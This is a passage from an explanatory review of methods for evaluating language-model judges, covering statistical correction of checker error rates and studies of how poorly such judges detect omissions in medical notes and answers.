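true rate = (observed rate + specificity − 1) ÷ (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

Rogan and Gladen published this correction in 1978, and *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) applies it to language-model judges. Suppose a checker with a sensitivity of 0.8 and a specificity of 0.9 flags 20% of claims. The corrected error rate is (0.2 + 0.9 − 1)/(0.8 + 0.9 − 1) = 0.1/0.7, or about 14%. Out of 1,000 claims, 143 are wrong, and the checker catches 114 of them and misses 29. It also flags 86 of the 857 correct claims, for a total of 200 flags.

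The corrected rate is less certain than it looks, because the evaluator has to estimate sensitivity and specificity from a hand-checked sample. If that sample contains *m*₁ errors and *m*₀ correct claims, and the checker has judged another *n* claims, Lee and colleagues give the variance of the corrected rate *r* as approximately:

variance = [*p*(1 − *p*)/*n* + (1 − *r*)² × *q*₀(1 − *q*₀)/*m*₀ + *r*² × *q*₁(1 − *q*₁)/*m*₁] ÷ (*q*₀ + *q*₁ − 1)²

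Here *p* is the observed rate, *q*₁ the sensitivity and *q*₀ the specificity. In the example, with 1,000 claims and a hand-checked sample of 100 errors and 100 correct claims, the 95% margin is about 8 percentage points, so the true rate could be anywhere from about 6% to 22%. More than three quarters of the variance comes from uncertainty about specificity, so checking more correct claims would narrow the margin most.

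The way an evaluator picks the sample also matters. Suppose someone reviews 100 flagged and 100 accepted claims from the example. They would expect to find about 57 errors among the flagged claims and four among the accepted ones, and might conclude that the checker catches 57 of 61 errors, or 93%. Its real sensitivity is 80%. The estimate is too high because the sample contains half of the flagged claims but only an eighth of the accepted ones.

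With separate samples like these, it is simpler to weight the two error rates directly:

true rate = share flagged × error rate among flagged claims + share accepted × error rate among accepted claims

In the example, this gives 0.2 × 0.57 + 0.8 × 0.036, or about 14% again. This method works for the set of claims the evaluator sampled from. For a new set with more or fewer errors, the Rogan–Gladen correction is the better choice, because both error rates would change even if the checker's sensitivity and specificity stayed the same.

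The correction still assumes that sensitivity and specificity stay the same. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) makes this point about reusing one hand-checked sample to correct scores for several models. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) used the correction to estimate how often two reviewers of a scientific paper made similar points. Its hand-checked pairs all involved AI reviews, and the researchers call it plausible but untested that the judge would make mistakes at the same rates when comparing two human reviews.

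SAFE's results show how much these rates can vary. In Zheng and colleagues' test, it accepted 66% of unsupported claims. On Huang and colleagues' research reports, its published scores imply that it accepted only about a fifth of the unsupported claims, but it also rejected 59% of the supported ones. A correction based on either test would give badly wrong results on the other.

The formula also becomes unstable when a checker is little better than guessing. If sensitivity and specificity are both 0.6, the denominator is 0.2, and a change of one point in the observed rate moves the corrected rate by five points. The corrected rate can also be negative. In the earlier example, a flag rate of 5% would give −7%, which would suggest that the estimated specificity was too low for those claims or that the sample was too small.

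A checker that misses most errors can have a low flag rate even when many claims are wrong. If 10% of claims are wrong, a checker that catches a fifth of errors and raises no false alarms will flag only 2% of claims. If it flags nothing, the formula gives a true error rate of zero, but *Catching One in Five* (2026), a study of AI agents that handle transactions, argues that separate human labels are needed to put a limit on the true rate in that case.

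## Finding what an answer leaves out

A judge can find errors by checking each statement in an answer, but an omission leaves no statement to check. To notice that the penicillin answer doesn't mention the Oxford team, a judge first has to think of the team, then search the answer for it. Since 2025, several groups have measured how much harder it is for language models to find omissions than errors, and one has found a partial remedy.

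### Missing lines in poems, numbers and code

In *AbsenceBench*, Fu, Shrivastava and colleagues (2025) tested the simplest form of the task. They removed about a tenth of the lines from a document, gave a model both the original and the shortened copy, and asked it to list the missing lines. The documents were long poems, sequences of numbers such as 117, 121, 125, and proposed code changes from GitHub. They scored each list with the F-measure.

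These are the scores for five of the 14 models, as percentages:

| Model | Poems | Numbers | Code | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, with reasoning | 87.3 | 95.4 | 30.9 | 71.2 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet, with reasoning | 72.7 | 96.0 | 40.0 | 69.6 |
| GPT-4.1 | 54.3 | 57.5 | 36.2 | 49.3 |
| GPT-4o | 38.4 | 48.1 | 39.4 | 42.0 |
| Mixtral 8x7B | 4.9 | 21.9 | 17.3 | 14.7 |

A simple program that compares two files could solve the whole test. The models date from 2025 or earlier, so the scores don't show what late-2026 models can do.

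For comparison, the researchers inserted lines about Harry Potter into the poems and the code and asked three models to find them. All three scored about 99.5% on the poems and at least 86.2% on the code. When the models had to find missing lines instead, they scored about 57 points lower on average across poems and code. Part of that gap may come from the choice of insertions, since a line about Harry Potter stands out in a computer program.

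Models also did worse when fewer lines were missing. Fu and colleagues suggest that a long gap is easier because the model can copy out a whole passage, whereas scattered gaps keep interrupting it. If the same holds for other texts, an answer with a single omission would be among the hardest to grade.

The researchers then put the words "missing line" in each gap. The average score rose from 66.9% to 83.3% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet without reasoning, from 35.5% to 52.1% for GPT-4.1 mini, and from 40.2% to 62.1% for Llama 4 Maverick. A row of underscores helped less, adding 11 to 14 points.

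Fu and colleagues think the difficulty comes from attention, the mechanism by which these models draw on other parts of a text as they write each word. Attention can pick out words that are present, but a gap has no words to pick out. The gain from the markers fits this explanation but doesn't prove it, because a marker also shows where a line is missing. The model then only has to look up the same place in the original.

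### A benchmark of clinical notes

Judges rarely have an original that differs from the answer only by a few deleted lines. Fox and colleagues, whose audit found clinicians' reference notes unreliable, built a more realistic test from medical consultations. The notes are the kind written by AI scribes, programs that listen to a consultation and draft the doctor's record of it. The consultations involve no real patients. Some come from public collections of acted or simulated consultations, and the researchers wrote the others.

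For each consultation, a model listed the facts in the transcript, and the researchers used the list to repair the note. They then copied the repaired notes and put one error in each copy. This gave 500 pairs. In 298 of them the copy has a fact removed, and in 202 it has a statement added or altered. The main tests use 495 of the pairs, including 293 omissions.

Removing a fact from a clinical note was difficult because about 32% of the facts in the repaired notes appeared in more than one place. When the researchers tried to remove every trace of a fact, a panel of models accepted only 71 of 126 attempts. The researchers therefore also included omissions that left a fragment or a full restatement of the fact elsewhere in the note.

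One GPT model judged the notes in eight ways, covering every combination of three choices:

- It checked only whether the transcript supported the note, or also whether anything important was missing.
- It answered yes or no, or gave a score from 0 to 10.
- It judged each note once, or eight times with the results combined.

The first measure is a paired score. The judge gets a point for ranking the flawed note below the intact version and half a point for a tie, so guessing gives 50%. The eight designs scored 79–94% when the error was an addition or alteration, but only 50–63% when it was an omission. The best design ranked the flawed note lower in 43% of the omission pairs and tied in another 41%, which added about 20 points to its score.

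Four of the designs had no instruction to look for missing facts, so they had little reason to mark a note down for an omission. The other four still did poorly:

| Design that checks completeness | Paired score, additions and alterations | Paired score, omissions | Notes with an omission flagged | Intact notes flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yes or no, asked once | 79.2% | 53.9% | 40.3% | 31.8% |
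| Yes or no, asked eight times | 86.9% | 59.1% | 42.3% | 32.1% |
| Score, asked once | 89.5% | 58.5% | 4.7% | 5.7% |
| Score, asked eight times | 93.9% | 63.4% | 8.3% | 6.5% |

The last two columns describe the task a judge would have in a clinic, where it grades a single note without an intact version to compare it with. This is harder than ordering a pair. Suppose a judge scores one intact note 8.6 and its flawed copy 8.4, and another intact note 8.2 and its flawed copy 8.0. It has ordered both pairs correctly, so its paired score is 100%. But to catch both flawed copies, it would have to flag every note below 8.5, including the intact note that scored 8.2.

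On single notes, the yes-or-no judges flagged about two fifths of the notes with omissions, but also almost a third of the intact ones. The judges that gave scores flagged few notes of either kind.

### Remedies that mostly produced more flags

Fox and colleagues tried five kinds of remedy, starting with the three design choices. Asking about completeness and using a 0–10 score each raised the paired score on omissions by about five points on average, and asking eight times raised it by about four. None of these changes made a judge useful on single notes. Asking about completeness, for example, led judges to flag more of the intact notes as well as more of the flawed ones.

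The researchers found the same effect on a separate set of medical texts in which physicians had labelled the errors. These texts contained no omissions, yet asking the judge whether they were complete led it to flag more of them, both with and without errors. The share flagged rose from 87.8% to 96.8% among texts with errors and from 52.8% to 72.9% among those without.

The fourth remedy was to reword a prompt that the researchers already used in their commercial work. Under the original prompt, omissions did not count as errors. Deleting that rule lowered the judge's detection of omissions from 16.4% to 13.1%. Adding an instruction to report important omissions raised it to 25.6%. All three versions flagged 12.1% of intact notes, so the added instruction improved detection without increasing false alarms, but the judge still missed about three quarters of the notes with omissions.

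Finally, they used GEPA, a program that tries out a prompt, has a model read the mistakes, and rewrites the prompt. In the main experiment, its best prompt for a judge that reads the whole note raised the paired score by only 0.4 points on new consultations, far less than the variation between repeated runs.

### Listing the facts before reading the note

The remedy that helped was to replace the question "Is anything missing?" with many questions of the form "Is this fact present?" Fox and colleagues' main version does this in separate steps:

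1. A model reads the transcript, without seeing the note, and lists about 39 facts.
2. Another model removes weak or repeated facts and grades the rest as critical, supporting or peripheral.
3. The judge reads the note and marks each fact as fully present, partly present or absent.
4. A model looks again for the facts marked absent. It can restore one only by quoting the words in the note that state it.
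5. The system flags the note if a critical fact is still absent.

Flagging a note when any critical fact is absent works much better than averaging its coverage. Intact notes covered 95.3% of their listed facts on average, and notes with an omission covered 92.9%, because one missing fact among 38 hardly changes the average. On a subset of the notes, a rule based on the average caught 7.6% of those with omissions, while flagging any absent critical fact caught 20.6% with the same share of false alarms.

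The other version came from an early GEPA run, which produced a prompt that had the judge list the important facts in the transcript, then look for each one in the note. The prompt had seemed useless because the judge flagged 23.0% of the notes with omissions and 21.9% of the intact ones. But the researchers had turned off the judge's reasoning and limited the length of its answer, so it had no room to follow the instruction. When they allowed it to reason, it gave most intact notes a perfect 10, so they could treat any lower score as a flag. They ran the judge three times on each note and took the majority verdict.

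| | Separate steps | Single prompt, with reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Notes with an omission flagged | 24.6% | 36.9% |
| Notes missing a critical fact flagged | 39.7% | 58.9% |
| Intact notes flagged | 2.7% | 6.2% |
| Cost per note | $0.45 | $0.046 |
| What a flag contains | the missing fact and its severity | a score below 10 |

Both versions clearly improve on the earlier judges, but they still missed most omissions. The single prompt missed 185 of the 293 flawed notes, and the separate steps missed 221. The researchers also chose both flagging rules after seeing some of the results, though the rule for the separate steps held up on the 162 omission pairs they had not used to devise it, catching 27.8% of them.

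Because the separate steps measure only recall, their paired score on additions and alterations was 66%. The single prompt, which also tells the judge to check the note's statements against the transcript, scored 98%. Anyone using the separate steps would need another judge to look for false statements.

### What the list contributed

Fox and colleagues conclude that listing the facts and then checking each one is what restores detection. Their comparisons on 131 omission pairs support this for the separate steps, but less clearly for the single prompt:

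| Judge | Paired score on omissions |
|---|---|
| Ordinary prompt, no reasoning | 57.0% |
| Ordinary prompt with the list of facts | 63.4% |
| Ordinary prompt with reasoning | 67.0% |
| Ordinary prompt with both | 69.9% |
| GEPA's prompt with reasoning | 66.9% |
| A separate verdict on each fact, no reasoning | 78.6% |

Having the list helped the judge somewhat, and giving a verdict on each fact helped it much more. But GEPA's prompt did no better than the ordinary prompt once both could reason, so reasoning alone could account for its gain on this measure. GEPA's prompt was usable on single notes because it gave intact notes a perfect 10. The researchers did not test whether the ordinary prompt with reasoning would do the same.

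The result also depends on the judge. With Gemini 3.1 Pro, an ordinary prompt that asked for a score caught 19.9% of the notes with omissions and flagged only 2.1% of the intact ones. No ordinary prompt achieved this combination with the GPT model. On the smaller set of notes, the same prompt caught 16.5%, compared with 22.1% when Gemini checked the listed facts separately, and both methods flagged 2.1% of the intact notes. The advantage of the separate steps therefore shrank to less than six points. Gemini's reasoning could not be turned off completely, which may explain some of its better performance. Even so, Gemini was much better at detecting additions and alterations than omissions.

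Another objection is that the separate steps resemble how the researchers built the benchmark, which also began with a list of facts from the transcript. They therefore tried a simpler method with different prompts, in which the judge model listed about 62 facts itself. This method's paired score on omissions was 82%, so the gain does not depend on one set of prompts. However, the method was useless as a detector without a new threshold, because it flagged 98.7% of intact notes for lacking at least one listed fact.

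### When the note states the fact elsewhere

Both versions failed when the note still stated the missing fact elsewhere. Of the 57 such omissions in the main test, the separate steps caught none and the single prompt caught four (7%), close to the rate at which it flagged intact notes.

It is debatable whether these cases are omissions. The researchers argue that a fact can be hard to find if it is missing from the section where a reader would look for it. In 55 of the 61 examples in the full benchmark, the remaining statement was under a different heading. But in 37 of them it was in the assessment or plan, where a doctor reading the whole note could find it. If these cases don't count as omissions, the detection rates rise to 31% for the separate steps and 44% for the single prompt, so both methods would still miss more than half of the remaining omissions.

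The researchers suggest checking each section of a note separately. This would find facts in the wrong section, but it would need rules about which section each fact belongs in.

### From planted omissions to real notes

Each flawed note in the benchmark has one planted error, while a real note can have several. Fox and colleagues therefore ran the judges on 261 notes from three commercial scribes. In a related study, a panel of models had confirmed omissions in 87 of these notes and found no errors in the other 174.

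| Judge | Notes with a confirmed omission flagged | Notes with no confirmed errors flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Best ordinary judge | 29.9% | 9.8% |
| Separate steps | 51.7% | 22.4% |
| Single prompt, with reasoning | 85.1% | 44.2% |

Detection and apparent false alarms were both higher than on the benchmark. Some of those alarms may be real omissions, because the panel was strict in confirming omissions and could have missed some. The separate steps found an average of two missing facts per note, compared with 1.1 in the benchmark.

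These results show that a threshold set on artificial notes may not suit real ones. When the researchers used the real notes to choose a new threshold for the single prompt, the prompt flagged 32.2% of notes with confirmed omissions and 5.2% of the others. That is still better than the ordinary judge, but it looks somewhat better than it would on new notes because the researchers tested the threshold on the same notes they used to choose it.

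The separate steps let a person see what each flag refers to. For 34 of the 45 notes they flagged correctly, the flag named an omission that the panel had confirmed, based on a comparison of the wording.

### How severe an omission is, and who decided

The separate steps flag only critical facts, so they depend on a judgement of importance. When two models graded the importance of the same 171 details without a written rubric, their agreement had a kappa of 0.18. With a rubric that defined the three grades by effect on the patient's care and the medical record, two models reached a kappa of 0.66 on 683 details.

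Besides the rubric, these tests also used different details and different models. The two models that graded without a rubric were successive versions from one developer, while the two that used it came from different developers. One might expect related models to agree more, so the choice of models probably does not explain the improvement, but the choice of details could explain part of it.

Fox, a physician who also designed the study, graded a sample of 20 facts without seeing the models' grades. Fox's grades matched the models' on 14 facts and were one grade away on the other six. Agreement was lower on facts that had been flagged because a model graded them critical. Of ten such facts, Fox initially called only one critical, then six after reading the model's reasons. All ten were at least worth recording, so the flags were useful even where the danger was less than critical.

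Fox also reviewed ten notes on which the separate steps and the best ordinary judge disagreed, without knowing which verdict came from which, and agreed with the separate steps on all ten. On two of them, the ordinary judge's verdict may have concerned a different fault from the one Fox was asked about. An outside clinician later applied the rubric to 12 findings from the study of commercial scribes, matching the existing grade on nine and differing by one grade on the other three. No clinician outside the research team has reviewed the judges' verdicts on the benchmark.

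The researchers did the study at Composo, where they build commercial evaluation tools, and they designed the method with separate steps themselves. They have released the benchmark, the prompts and the judges' verdicts on it, so others can repeat the main comparisons. They withheld the text of the commercial notes, so the part of the study that uses those notes is harder to check.

### Judging medical answers without a transcript

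In *Same Verdict, Different Reasons*, DeLucia, Huang and colleagues (2026) reached a similar result on a different task. They used three models to judge whether chatbots' answers to medical questions left out anything important to a patient's safety. The models had no transcript to consult, so they had to rely on their own knowledge of what a good answer should contain.

The test used 540 MedExpert answers that clinicians had checked for omissions and 1,281 HealthBench answers for which clinicians had listed what each should include. Each judge's score was how often it would rate a randomly chosen complete answer above a randomly chosen incomplete one. Guessing gives 0.5, and the judges scored between 0.49 and 0.66. To catch 90% of the incomplete answers, clinicians would have had to review at least 90% of all answers.

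Adding examples and more detailed instructions made the judges call more answers incomplete. With one rubric on HealthBench, the F-measure of Llama 3.3 70B rose from 0.07 to 0.61, but its ability to tell complete answers from incomplete ones rose only from 0.53 to 0.63. GPT-5 Mini's ability to tell them apart fell from 0.64 to 0.58 after the same change.

A judge and the clinicians could also agree that an answer was incomplete but disagree about what it left out. When both called an answer incomplete, their reasons fully matched only 24.6% of the time. In one case, the clinician wanted the answer to advise a pregnant patient to avoid weights that could drop on her abdomen, while the judge wanted it to warn about conditions such as pre-eclampsia. Both could be right, so a mismatch does not prove that the judge's reason was bad.

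The source of the list matters in this study. Judges scored 0.85 to 0.93 on HealthBench, where they received clinicians' lists, and 0.50 to 0.51 on MedExpert, where a model wrote the lists. DeLucia and colleagues exclude the HealthBench result because GPT-4.1 had used the same lists to decide which answers were complete, so it shows only that models agree with one another about which listed items are present.

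Other evidence is mixed. Fox and colleagues cite a 2026 experiment by Chen and colleagues, in which models reviewing answer keys caught inserted items six to seven times as often as omitted ones, and a study of mental-health chatbots by Hussain and colleagues that found the opposite. Hussain's study used the F-measure, which tends to be higher for the more common kind of error, so its result does not establish that omissions were easier to spot.

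### Showing a reviewer what may be missing

A tool can catch more omissions if a person is willing to check more possible omissions. In *CARE*, Bedi, Lin and colleagues (2026) built a system that marks up AI-written medical summaries for a clinician. It handles errors and omissions separately, highlighting unsupported sentences in the summary and sentences in the source that the summary may have left out.

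To find omissions, a model rates every source sentence for importance and for how well the summary covers it. The system shows the clinician the sentences that pass a threshold on both ratings. Bedi and colleagues used documents with known omissions to set the two thresholds together, so that with 95% confidence the average share of omissions left unshown is at most 15%. If they set the thresholds one at a time, the second could hide omissions that the first had let through, and the guarantee would no longer hold.

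These are the results for four kinds of document:

| Source | Omissions shown | Source sentences shown | Unsupported sentences caught | Summary sentences flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Radiology findings | 90.4% | 26.4% | 82.9% | 24.4% |
| Consultation transcripts | 88.7% | 29.3% | 87.5% | 13.7% |
| Records of hospital stays | 89.5% | 62.0% | 85.7% | 13.5% |
| Notes for discharge summaries | 90.9% | 65.7% | 94.9% | 22.6% |

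The system showed about nine tenths of the omissions, but for long records the clinician would have to read most of the source. This is largely because GPT-5, which supplied the labels, marked 61% of the sentences in the discharge notes as important and missing from the summary. The summaries were about a tenth as long as the notes, so they could hardly have included all of those sentences. By these labels, about 84% of the sentences shown from the discharge notes were omissions, compared with about 35% for consultation transcripts.

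The guarantee also covers only what GPT-5 labeled as an omission. Two clinicians checked its labels on 46 documents. On the consultation transcripts, the F-measure between GPT-5 and the clinicians was 0.66, not far below the 0.72 between the two clinicians. Much of the disagreement is therefore about what a summary should contain, and a better detector would not resolve it.

### How often people notice omissions

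In 75 reviews of summaries, clinicians working without the system found 50.4% of the omissions. Bedi and colleagues report that coverage rose to 79.0% with the system, and the reviews took no longer. But the clinicians themselves found only 60.3%, so they seem to have passed over some of the omissions that the system displayed.

Omissions may be no harder for people to spot than false statements. PCMED Project's *Do Physicians Correctly Identify Errors in AI Generated Responses* describes a 2025 simulation by Biro and colleagues in which 20 primary care physicians reviewed AI-drafted replies to 18 patient messages. Four of the drafts contained planted errors. According to a summary by epocrates, a medical reference service, 13 to 15 of the physicians did not adequately address the errors. Fox and colleagues report that the physicians caught omissions about as often as objective errors, between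 a quarter and a third of the time for each.

This is weak evidence that the two kinds of error are equally easy to notice, because there were only four flawed drafts. One unusually obvious omission or well-hidden false statement could have made the rates look alike. *For the record*, a review of research on AI scribes, instead concludes from simulation studies that omissions may be particularly difficult for clinicians to identify, because they have to notice what is missing rather than correct what is there.
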